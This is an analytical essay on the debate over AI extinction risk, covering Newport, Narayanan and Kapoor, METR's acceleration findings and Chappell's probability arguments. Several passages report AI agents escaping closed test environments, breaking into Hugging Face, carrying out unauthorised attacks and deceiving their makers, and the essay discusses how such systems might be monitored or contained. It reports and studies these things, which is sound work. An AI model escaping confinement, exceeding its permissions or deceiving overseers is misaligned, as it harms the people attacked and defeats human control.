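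There is better evidence about Anthropic, which gave the testing organisation METR unusually deep access for an investigation. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent progress from speeding up further.

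Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which the company says it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

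A doubling of speed doesn't lead to superintelligence unless the gains compound. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the next generation of AI takes 12 months to build and that every later generation takes a fixed multiple q of the time before it. If q is less than 1, an endless series of generations would take

T = 12 / (1 − q)

months. With q at 0.5, that comes to 24 months, so there would be no limit to the number of generations within two years. If q is 1 or more, because each improvement is harder to find than the last, the series never finishes and there is no explosion. METR measured a speed-up at one company over one period, which doesn't tell us q. Cotra's warning that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year is explicitly conditional on the acceleration compounding.

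Newport also told his listeners that most computer scientists think recursive self-improvement is nonsense, but he cited no survey. Some sceptics remain, including the futurist Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*. But the editor's introduction to that essay describes belief in a "fast takeoff", in which AI rapidly improves itself, as widespread among AI researchers and entrepreneurs. Newport can fairly say that nobody has shown AI improving itself without people, but he can no longer treat the weaker version, in which people are still involved, as fiction, because METR appears to have measured it.

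### The philosopher's fallacy

Newport also has a theory about how intelligent people came to treat superintelligence as inevitable. They start by imagining a superintelligent AI as a thought experiment, then work out in detail what it might do and how hard it would be to contain. Newport has no objection to this as philosophy, and he thinks Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is a good book. But he says that after years of studying the consequences, people forget that they made up the original assumption. He calls this the philosopher's fallacy.

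In an essay accompanying the podcast, Newport traces the mistake to the release of ChatGPT, after which people shifted from asking what would happen "if" superintelligence arrived to asking what would happen "when" it did. He imagines a bioethicist who reads *Jurassic Park* and spends twenty years calculating how high a fence must be to hold a cloned raptor. Eventually a colleague would point out that nobody knows how to clone a dinosaur, and that bioethicists have designer babies and genetic privacy to think about.

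The safety researcher who commented under the essay used the analogy to argue the opposite. If tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and some of the field's founders were warning that success might kill everyone, then people should certainly be giving talks on electric fences. This reply seems right. Nobody is racing to clone a dinosaur, but Newport himself later complained that OpenAI and Anthropic are obsessed with building superintelligence, which makes the reply harder for him to reject.

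The researcher also gave a reason to think superintelligence is possible, which Newport had found missing from Yudkowsky's interview. Human brains can do things far beyond any language model, using some procedure that people haven't discovered yet. Once that procedure runs on computer chips, it could work much faster and at a much larger scale, without a self-improving loop. Another reader replied that mind reading should also be possible in principle, since the brain is physical, but we are probably nowhere near doing it. The argument from brains is a good reason to think superintelligence is possible, but little help in predicting when it might arrive.

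Newport's evidence that Yudkowsky commits the fallacy is weaker than the general point. When Klein asked about people who think progress is stalling, Yudkowsky said he would tell "these Johnny-come-lately kids" to get off his lawn, because he had been worried since 2003, before modern neural networks worked. Newport took this as a claim that only early believers may speak. Dotterrer and the safety researcher instead took Yudkowsky to mean that his fear never depended on language models, so their limits don't refute it. Their reading is more natural, although Yudkowsky's answer still doesn't explain how anyone would build the machine.

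The opposite mistake is to move from "nobody knows how to build this" to "we needn't prepare for it". Newport comes close to it when he ends the essay by writing, "I'll start worrying about Tyrannosaurus paddocks once you convince me" that we are close to cloning dinosaurs. This fits the critics' complaint better than anything else he has written on the subject, because he is asking for the danger to be near before anyone works on it. That condition would be reasonable if learning to control a superintelligence took less time than building one, but Newport doesn't discuss how long it would take to learn.

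### The danger Newport expects

By September 2026 Newport was writing about a danger he did expect from AI, which he thought could do a great deal of harm without being superintelligent. He had not changed his mind about superintelligence. In his essay of 10 September, he wrote that it might be impossible and that, if it wasn't, it would still require many key innovations.

Newport attributes the danger to a narrow class of agents. People give these agents hacking tools, remove the language model's usual refusals, put few or no checks on what the program may execute, and leave it running for long periods without supervision. Ordinary coding agents, by contrast, have long lists of commands they will not execute. Newport cites an OpenAI scan of tens of millions of coding-agent records, which found no high-severity incidents. OpenAI has an interest in a low number, but the result fits Newport's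 claim that the risk depends on how people set the agents up.

Newport then applies this to Hubinger's warning that AI could kill all humans. He says that Hubinger is "really referring to" agents powered by language models, and probably to the kind that broke into Hugging Face in July. This is a strange reading, because in the post that Newport quotes, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment "for superintelligence". Newport answered a worry about a future system by describing a present one. If today's agents can't become superintelligent, as Newport believes, then Hubinger's fear is misplaced, but it still has to be shown that they can't.

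Newport thinks the companies build such agents because they are chasing superintelligence, and that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about damage along the way. He compares OpenAI's July experiments to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one will go long enough without crashing to win a navigation contest. He grants that OpenAI's plans to sell shares may have added pressure, but says his sources have persuaded him that belief in a transformed future matters more.

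Readers of the two essays suggested other causes. One pointed out that models from Meta and the Chinese model Kimi K3 had also escaped from closed test environments, which would be odd if the trouble came from the peculiar beliefs of two companies. Another blamed the technology industry's old habit of releasing products first and fixing them later. Newport's unnamed sources may be right about OpenAI and Anthropic, but if competition and haste are enough to produce such experiments, replacing the believers with ordinary managers would not end the experiments.

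Whatever the cause, Newport wants somebody to intervene. He called a proposed boycott of the two companies' consumer products "a good start" and suggested that Congress might act next. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another sceptic about extinction, proposed the boycott. He argued in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026) that the companies were, by their own admission, doing something "irreversible and incredibly dangerous" without public consent.

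In his second op-ed for *The New York Times*, Newport argues that Congress should ask the companies to justify the particular experiments that cause trouble, and ask why OpenAI did not stop after the first unauthorised attack. He also asks why nobody has pursued criminal liability for running systems that their makers knew would probably commit crimes. He expects the harm to grow as the agents become more powerful, and he wants action before that happens.

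Newport's remedy overlaps with what people who fear extinction want, because ending the race to build more powerful unsupervised agents would presumably slow any route to superintelligence that depends on them. But Yudkowsky goes much further. He told Klein that he would track the specialised chips and put them in a limited number of internationally supervised data centres, with a switch to turn everything off. Newport would leave most AI research alone, which makes sense only if he is right that a few badly run experiments are the main danger.

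### Beliefs and their origins

Newport's op-ed of 5 September in *The New York Times* was about where the fear of AI came from. In the version that Ara reprinted, he begins in the 1990s with the Extropians, a movement that expected technology to bring a golden future. Yudkowsky joined them as a teenager, came to think that they underestimated how hard it would be to control a superintelligence, and wrote the essays around which a community of self-described Rationalists formed. Newport then describes their influence on AI companies. Yudkowsky introduced two founders of DeepMind to their first major investor. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, reportedly ran a weekly reading group on Yudkowsky's work. The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI partly because they thought it took alignment too lightly.

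The history may well be accurate, but it doesn't show whether superintelligence is possible or dangerous. People can reach a true belief for odd reasons. A woman who checks her boiler because a fortune-teller warned her about gas may still find a leak. To show that the fear is mistaken, Newport needs his claims about language models and self-improvement, and the strength of those claims doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's contact with Extropians.

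The history affects how much we should learn from the companies' warnings. If Altman and Amodei have talked this way for years, another grave statement from either of them is not a sign that a laboratory has just found something alarming. Newport's claim was about as modest. In the original English, which Zappable quotes, he wrote that such talk "doesn't necessarily mean that they discovered frightening new evidence". Zappable complains that the op-ed dismisses such people. That goes a little beyond what Newport states, but he calls the most alarmed of them eccentrics and says that they distract us, which encourages readers to dismiss them. Five days later he called the Anthropic employees "far too weird" for anyone to expect reasonable conduct from them.

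In his essay on whether AI safety is a corporate plot, Alexander shows that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is good evidence that Amodei is sincere, which counts against Newport's story. But it also supports Newport's claim that the belief came before the technology that is supposed to justify it.

But Newport also claims that the most alarmist statements come from the people closest to Rationalism. Alexander counters with the survey by Grace and colleagues, where over half the researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers and concludes that they are not concerned. The results may be compatible, since a researcher can give extinction a 10 per cent chance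 and still worry more about something else. Either way, a concern that half the field shares to some degree is too common to attribute to one Californian subculture.

The people Newport offers as counterexamples have interests of their own. He praises the moderation of Jensen Huang, who says that science fiction is no help in thinking about AI, but Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI laboratories use. If we discount Amodei's opinion because of where it came from, we should also discount Huang's because of what he sells. We would then have to argue about the AI systems themselves.

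### Whether talk of extinction distracts us

Newport's most practical complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. In the op-ed he lists cyberattacks, heavy use of resources, damage to education and to our ability to think, and floods of worthless content. If Ford's cars began catching fire, he writes, we wouldn't let the chief executive change the subject to how unprepared we are for flying cars. In a PBS interview he used the term "doom trolling" for AI companies' habit of warning their customers about future devastation.

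Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, blames the activists more than the companies. He thinks superintelligence will presumably come eventually, but he doesn't think it would wipe us out. He argues that constant attention to extinction "has made the situation worse" because investors put in billions more each time somebody announces that AI could kill everyone. This makes the companies richer and more powerful, which is a danger in itself. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, makes the related charge that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep us safe from it.

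Investment in AI has grown alongside the warnings, but it would also have grown if the products were improving. Marcus gives no evidence to distinguish between these explanations. Alexander replies that the companies' leaders held these views before they had anything to sell. That answers the charge of a deliberate plot but doesn't address Marcus's claim about the effects.

The distraction argument works only if attention is so scarce that time spent on extinction is taken from other harms, and if more attention would reduce those harms. The loss must also be greater than the benefit of the warnings, and that benefit depends on how serious the danger is, as Freitas-Groff objected to Pinker.

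Hoes and Gilardi tested whether attention is scarce in this way in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present effects on society or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more in any case. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the argument, but it doesn't cover legislators or newspaper editors, who have a fixed number of hours or pages.

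The reaction to Coxon's resignation also fits the argument badly. Marcus quoted Hubinger's warning about extinction as a reason to boycott the companies now, while telling readers not to worry much about extinction. Newport had been trying to write less about AI hype, but he called the Anthropic employees' posts his "last straw" and began asking for an investigation. Both men thought the warnings were wrong about the future, and they responded by demanding action on what the companies were already doing.

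## Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to prepare without estimating extinction

Pinker and Newport try to show that the extinction scenarios are wrong. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, share many of their doubts but start by asking what governments should do while experts still disagree. They gave their answer in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). By coincidence, it came out two weeks after "AI 2027", and many readers took the two as rival views of the future.

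Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they don't mean trivial. They accept that its capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. But they think capability is dangerous only when it brings power, meaning the ability to change the world, and that people can control how much power they give to machines. They therefore rely less on alignment than on ordinary limits on what a system may do, such as audits, restricted access and automatic shut-offs.

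### What makes a risk speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when we don't know whether it is zero and further observation or research could tell us. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or miss, and the 2 per cent reflected the limits of the measurements, so further measurements could and did settle the question. But they say that if an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 per cent, the number mostly reflects events that have yet to happen, and more observation is unlikely to settle it.

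A risk can be speculative in this sense without being silly or remote, and the label is a reason to investigate it. Astronomers kept measuring the asteroid YR4 because they did not know whether it would hit.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that by far the most speculative risk they discuss is catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions. The paperclip story assumes that somebody would put a system that takes orders absurdly literally in charge of the world's resources. They reply that a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might steal them, and its owners would then shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important. Pinker makes much the same point about testing. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider a machine that behaves well only until it has enough power, and acknowledge that researchers have already seen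 some deception in leading models. They consider deception an engineering problem, since people can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it.

The fear of misaligned AI falls partly on each side of their line. As with the asteroid, researchers might find out whether a particular training method produces deceptive machines. But whether companies would connect such a machine to a power grid depends on decisions nobody has made yet, as with nuclear war. If researchers found that no method in use produces such machines, the risk would disappear whatever the companies decided. Otherwise, we would still have to guess what the companies would do.

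### Choosing policies without a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor don't want estimates of speculative risks to drive policy, partly because they consider the estimates groundless. But even with a good estimate, a government would not know what its policies would do. Licences that restrict powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but they would also leave many businesses dependent on the same few models, so a single flaw could expose all of them. Spreading AI widely would reduce that dependence but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise between the two approaches would work.

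They also argue on political grounds that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle rules out many policies. In its reply to the essay, the AI Futures Project asks whether Narayanan and Kapoor's own wish to stop AI from entrenching discrimination would pass the test.

They conclude that governments should prefer robust policies, which help, or at least do no harm, if the main assumptions behind them turn out to be false. Suppose, as a made-up example, that strict licensing would be worth 100 points if superintelligence is coming and would cost 20 points if it isn't, while better computer security for hospitals would be worth 10 points either way. If p is the probability that superintelligence is coming, the expected value of licensing is

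100p − 20(1 − p) = 120p − 20

which is greater than 10 only if p is above 0.25. People who disagree about p will disagree about licensing, but all of them can support the hospitals. The price of that agreement is high if superintelligence does arrive, because we would then have 10 points instead of 100.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor's central policy is resilience, which they define, following Marchant and Stevens, as a system's capacity to deal with harm and keep its essential functions. In practice, this means acting before anything goes wrong, both to make harms less severe and to make it less likely that a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model, leads to harm at all.

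They sort the measures into four groups. The first protects institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press. The second builds knowledge and skill, through research on risks, openness from developers and more technical expertise in government. The third includes early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders using AI against attackers. They expect these three groups to help whatever happens. The fourth includes releasing models openly, encouraging competition and having several regulators instead of one. They admit that the measures in this last group might make a superintelligence harder to control, but recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course.

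Narayanan and Kapoor defended the approach in May 2026, after the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view of AI and jobs but not their view of its dangers. According to their reply, Thompson (2026) concluded in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that AI isn't normal and that its risks justify extraordinary rules on what companies may sell. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), they answered with the history of computer security. Programs that search software for weaknesses have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. These programs became mainly defensive tools because the people who run a system can examine it more closely than an attacker can. Society coped with computer worms through better software, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers.

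For biological weapons, they recommend checking orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, since an attacker needs ingredients and laboratory skill as well as instructions. These defences also work against human attackers. They argue that controls on AI models work only until somebody finds a cheaper way to train one, and openly available models are already just months behind the best.

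The history of computer security partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. They concede that attackers had the advantage for a while, when fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are now at real risk. They also concede that the American government has done little to build resilience, even where both sides in the AI debate agree on what it should do. A defence that depends on many agencies working well together may never get built. We should therefore compare licensing with the resilience that governments are likely to deliver, though this difficulty doesn't make licensing any more effective.

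### Whether slow adoption leaves time

The essay's best-known claim is that AI will change society over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of a method, the making of useful products, people's decisions to use them, and the slow changes in organisations and laws that let a technology spread. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

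Safety concerns slow adoption further. The company Epic sold hospitals a program to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in real use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Such failures make people cautious, which gives everyone time to notice problems and respond.

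The AI Futures Project replied in mid-2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to Scott Alexander. It argues that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads, while Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most careful ones. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Many of these users had not waited for an institution's approval.

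Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). They said that such figures count people who have tried AI, but that how much people use it and for what matters instead. In a survey by the American Medical Association, only about 12 per cent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The two sets of doctors evidently answered different questions. On the economy, Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument, because a lawyer can consult a chatbot twice a month without changing how a law firm is organised.

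However, slow adoption by lawyers would not protect us from extinction. The AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. A laboratory can use its newest model for research without waiting for other organisations to adopt it, and *AI as Normal Technology* expressly leaves out military AI. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wrote in May 2026 that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. The models that broke into Hugging Face were experimental and only one company was running them, so the slow spread of technology gave nobody time to respond.

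### The objection to setting speculative risks apart

The fifth of the AI Futures Project's six points is that speculative risk is not a coherent category. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war as well as about AI. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 per cent or more. Someone who knew the future would give either nuclear war or an AI catastrophe a probability of 0 or 100 per cent. Unknown facts could decide whether each happens, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon or whether future AIs will behave like agents.

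This refutes the idea of a sharp boundary, but the two cases may still differ in how uncertain they are, and even according to the reply, AI is the harder one. Narayanan and Kapoor's own list of serious risks has a similar problem, though. They worry that AI will erode social trust, but nobody has a precise model of that either, and research might show that it doesn't happen.

The reply also argues that setting speculative risks aside would be a mistake even if we could identify them. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two groups of people who thought differently about the new coronavirus. One group extended the curve of infections and expected a pandemic. The other relied on the fact that the world rarely changes quickly, and considered the worst outcomes unlikely without being able to say why. The AI Futures Project compares Narayanan and Kapoor to the second group and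 accuses them of treating great uncertainty about a danger as proof of safety.

Covid-19 is an imperfect comparison, because people had lived through pandemics before and could watch this one spreading in Wuhan. The curve for AI shows rising capability, but whether that would lead to extinction is disputed. The accusation is also too broad, because Narayanan and Kapoor would fund research on the risks and build warning systems, which nobody certain of safety would do. It is fairer when applied to their fourth group of measures, where they would accept a greater danger from superintelligence in return for benefits in a world without it.

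The sixth point concerns timing. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have planned for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity. They therefore saw no need to look beyond the advanced AI they describe, and expected to be better able to prepare for what comes next once that AI arrives. The AI Futures Project guesses from the comparison that they have a gap of 50 to 100 years in mind. It replies that even a crisis that far away may deserve some work now, because we regret that earlier generations overused antibiotics, built too few houses and neglected nuclear power.

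These examples show that delay can do serious harm when people know roughly what to do, but they don't show that a planner in 1780 could have written useful rules for power stations. Still, some preparations don't require a detailed picture of the danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor's own case for resilience assumes. They can therefore argue that we can't yet design defences specific to a later stage of AI, but they can't consistently say that preparing for it is useless.

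### What the two sides then agreed

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer the reply point by point. In their September guide they wrote that it "mostly talks past us", and they did not address the argument about speculative risk. They did explain that recursive self-improvement worries them so little because they think the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie largely outside AI systems, in the need for real-world data and the way institutions work, so a better design could not remove them. In a footnote they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

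In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three people who wrote "AI 2027". The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in the magazine Asterisk. It uses the term "strong AGI" for systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. All five agreed that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that it would not be normal if somebody built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no current system should control data centres or nuclear weapons. They also wanted governments to watch for a secret "intelligence explosion".

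This is a substantial concession to caution by two people who consider the catastrophe speculative. They still disagree with the other three about what would work. Narayanan and Kapoor think outside controls can manage AI even if alignment fails, while "AI 2027" predicts that such controls will fail as machines become increasingly superhuman. All five also predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science on its own. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 suggests that this was too cautious, at least for mathematics.

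Narayanan has since stated the condition more openly. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a conference of AI researchers in July that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. In November he and Kapoor helped to found a research organisation that will measure progress towards it as an early warning. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced in their first test. They also write that resilience, the most neglected defence, "must become central". METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed concerns the process that Narayanan and Kapoor say would make them more likely to be wrong, though it is not the discontinuity Narayanan describes.

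### How this differs from Pinker and Newport

Pinker's main reason for calm about extinction depends on his beliefs about intelligence and motives, and he loses it if those beliefs are wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor share his view that intelligence is not a single quantity, but they designed most of their recommendations to be useful even if they are mistaken. They also want more than the legal liability that Pinker favours, since it can be hard to prove which system caused a harm.

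Newport bases his argument on the limits of language models, and says he will worry once somebody convinces him that superintelligence is close. A more capable model would not change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds, because their argument is about what happens between an invention and its effects. Newport also wants Congress to question two companies about particular experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, which would leave much of the work to hospitals, software firms and laboratories that sell DNA, so that a dangerous model from any source would do less damage.

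Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of the observable-threat rule's evidence claim, because they reject numerical estimates of extinction. They reject its decision claim, because they want action on risks that nobody can quantify. They accept its priorities claim conditionally, saying that if AI is normal technology, inequality, surveillance and the decline of democracy matter far more than the catastrophic risks.

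### Harm that allows no recovery

Resilience includes both preventing a shock from becoming a disaster and recovering afterwards. Prevention is still worthwhile when the threat is extinction. A laboratory that refuses to make a dangerous virus helps to prevent the death of everyone just as it helps to prevent the death of thousands. But recovery is impossible if nobody survives, and people cannot improve their defences after the first failure the way they did with computer worms. The AI Futures Project writes of getting "exactly one chance" to handle the greatest risk.

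A permanent tyranny would leave survivors but take away the courts, newspapers and elections they would need to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal does rather better in this case, because spreading power among many people and institutions makes such a tyranny harder to establish. But the proposal would have to work before the tyranny took hold.

Everything then depends on prevention, which for them means many layers of defence. If an attack must get past n independent layers, and each fails with probability f, then all of them fail with probability

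P = fⁿ

With five layers that each fail one time in five, the chance that all five fail is 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that the attacker can defeat every layer at once, the total rises to just over 5 per cent, and a sixth layer would hardly change it. These numbers are invented, but the two sides disagree about how likely such an attacker is. The AI Futures Project compares a hostile superintelligence to a national spy agency, which ordinary computer security cannot keep out, and warns that the AI systems guarding us might be misaligned too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people acting with the help of AI to remain a match for any machine.

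Narayanan and Kapoor's promise to change course if necessary is also hard to keep for one measure they favour, the open release of model weights, which are the numbers that make a model work. Once a company has published them, anybody can copy them. A government that later came to fear superintelligence could forbid new releases, but it could not recall the old ones.

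## The critics' case against counting only visible threats

The critics' complaint against the observable-threat rule is about mistakes that, like the release of an open model, nobody can undo. Set out strictly, their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An extinction can never appear in the records of people who survive to read them.
2. Some harms, such as extinction or a permanent tyranny, are irreversible.
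3. Preparing for such a harm takes time, perhaps more time than passes between its first visible sign and the harm itself.
4. Until that sign appears, people who count only observed harm will reach the same verdict whether the danger is real or not.
5. Their verdict therefore cannot tell us whether we are safe from such harms, and we need other evidence.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is the observation selection effect that Torres raised against Pinker. In symbols,

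P(no past extinction | great danger, someone looks) = P(no past extinction | small danger, someone looks) = 1

so the absence of a past extinction doesn't tell us whether the danger is great or small. But the record still has plenty to teach. Fossils show that other species died out, and craters show where asteroids landed. With AI there is a simpler difficulty. The record covers thousands of years without a superintelligence, so it would tell us little about the effects of one even if extinctions did leave witnesses.

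Like extinction, delaying AI can cause irreversible harm. If AI could have produced a cure in 2035 and we get it in 2045, the deaths in between can't be undone. Still, unlike extinction, delay leaves a society able to change its mind.

Waiting for a clear sign of danger is safe only if the time between that sign and the last moment when action would help is longer than the time we need to prepare. Nobody knows either length for AI. Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, gives a rough idea of how much preparation might matter. He thinks the chance of doom would be 20 percentage points lower with an excellent alignment team that had years and plenty of computing power than with a mediocre team working in a rush.

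*Rock is Strong* uses a story from Alexander to illustrate the premise that the verdict is the same either way. A guard at a pillow shop gets up to check whenever he hears a noise, and it has always been the wind. Robbers might come once in a decade or two. If he decides that every noise is the wind, he will be right nearly every time, but the owner will be paying him for nothing, because he will ignore the robbers too.

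But the guard could also get up only when he hears glass break, which would be a sensible way of waiting for evidence. Some AI disasters might likewise give a sign. Alexander puts the chance of a "warning shot" at 50 per cent, by which he means a disaster or near-disaster that frightens people about AI as much as 11 September frightened them about terrorism, and that comes before humans lose the ability to stop a hostile AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a real danger would give such a warning half the time and that there would be no warning if the danger were unreal. Someone who began at 20 per cent and reached the critical moment without a warning should then lower the estimate to

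(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.11

or 11 per cent. A quiet period is therefore some evidence of safety, though only once a warning would have been due, and it leaves much of the original worry in place.

The argument works against anyone who accepts only observed harm as evidence, but neither Pinker nor Newport is that strict. The argument also gives no reason to think AI is dangerous, since the same premises apply to every irreversible harm anyone might imagine.

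### Chappell's minimal argument

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2026) tries to make the case for AI precautions with as few assumptions as he can. He starts from the claim that superintelligence is only a matter of time, because nothing makes it impossible in principle and we shouldn't count on politics to prevent it. He argues that we can't be confident it is more than a decade away, and he thinks reasonable people should allow at least a 1 per cent chance that it arrives within five years. He adds that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it. Even without sudden jumps in capability, people might gradually lose control over their own affairs. He concludes that we urgently need research and precautions, because we shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment.

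This argument could persuade someone who cares only about near-term threats, because Chappell counts a 1 per cent chance within a decade as a near-term threat. However, his 1 per cent is the chance of getting a technology we might not survive, which is higher than the chance of dying from it. If such a technology had, say, a one in ten chance of killing us, the overall risk would be one in a thousand.

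In an earlier essay, *X-Risk Agnosticism*, Chappell explains how somebody who isn't an expert might arrive at a figure. We could reason from history, in which humanity has never wiped itself out. We could reason from the silence of the galaxy, which might mean that civilisations usually destroy themselves before they spread. We could also defer to specialists, or judge their arguments ourselves. Since Chappell doesn't know which method is best, he divides his confidence among them:

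P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here each p is the risk according to one method and each w is the share of confidence we give that method. If we give 90 per cent of our confidence to a method on which there is practically no risk and 10 per cent to one on which the risk is 10 per cent, the combined risk is about 1 per cent. This is roughly Chappell's own estimate for all existential catastrophes this century, although he admits that his numbers are "basically made-up". He compares this to living near a nuclear power plant. The chance of a catastrophic failure in his lifetime may be below one in a thousand, but he would still want the plant to employ safety engineers.

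The result depends heavily on how much confidence we give the gloomy method. If we cut its share in the example from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the risk falls to one in ten thousand. David Thorstad, another philosopher, calls the habit of granting such shares without argument "the nontrivial probability gambit" in *Epistemics (Part 10)*. He thinks a claim that initially looks implausible needs extensive argument before we give it a probability high enough to act on. Chappell has answered that people disagree about what looks implausible, and that neither side may treat its own starting point as the default. He is right, but by the same reasoning he can't treat 1 per cent as the default.

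Fergusq, a commenter on Chappell's essay, disputed the figure. The commenter argued that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is far below 1 per cent unless we have strong evidence for it, and that language models don't provide that evidence because superintelligence requires something else entirely. The commenter also pointed out that in 1843 Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine could do, about a hundred years before anyone built a general-purpose digital computer.

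Chappell replied that people in Lovelace's time could have thought rapid progress unusually likely and still been about 99 per cent sure that they would soon hit an obstacle. He proposed asking whether somebody at the end of history would list our period among the hundred greatest periods of breakthrough in computing before superintelligence. If so, and if superintelligence was equally likely to follow any of them, the chance that it follows ours is about 1 per cent. The test assumes that a hundred is roughly the right number, which nobody can know. METR's finding that AI probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic has weakened the commenter's main reason, because language models could hasten the invention of something quite unlike themselves.

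### What a dismissal rests on

Chappell often can't tell whether other philosophers who confidently dismiss the risk from AI are confident that it is negligible or think we should ignore it even though it isn't. He finds both positions unreasonable, but the first is a claim about the world and the second is a claim about how to decide, so they need different arguments. How to answer Pinker and Newport therefore depends on which position they hold.

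In his September letter, Pinker stood by his claim that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous". That leaves out the scenarios that aren't preposterous. If there were twenty routes to extinction and nineteen were absurd, the risk would depend on the twentieth. Pinker is unlikely to estimate the total risk, given his contempt for such figures. Yet his joke in November about Marco Rubio's nomination works only if he thinks extinction by AI is less likely than the nomination. So he seems to have a rough estimate, and could say whether it is low enough to neglect.

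Newport wrote on 10 September that "Anthropic and OpenAI are *not* able to create superintelligent AI". A few sentences later he said of such machines, "We don't even know if they're possible." The two statements are compatible, just as a doctor can be sure that no clinic will offer a cure for ageing next year without knowing whether one is possible. Newport bases his confidence on missing innovations. That is again a claim about the world, but it doesn't establish how soon those innovations will come. Newport doesn't say whether he would reject even Chappell's figure of 1 per cent within five years. If he wouldn't, his refusal to worry yet about dinosaur paddocks is a decision to ignore a risk that may not be negligible.

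Chappell's question leaves out an answer that the commenter fergusq gave, which is that someone might accept that the risk is real but think more effort wouldn't reduce it. Fergusq argued that researchers can't study a technology that doesn't exist, and that companies, universities and governments already take the danger seriously enough. Chappell replied that he didn't know enough about safety research to judge. The claim about research was too strong even in January, because researchers can study deception in existing models and some of what they learn may carry over. It is fair to ask whether enough people already do this work, and asking doesn't require denying any of Chappell's premises.

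### From "we cannot know" to "it will be fine"

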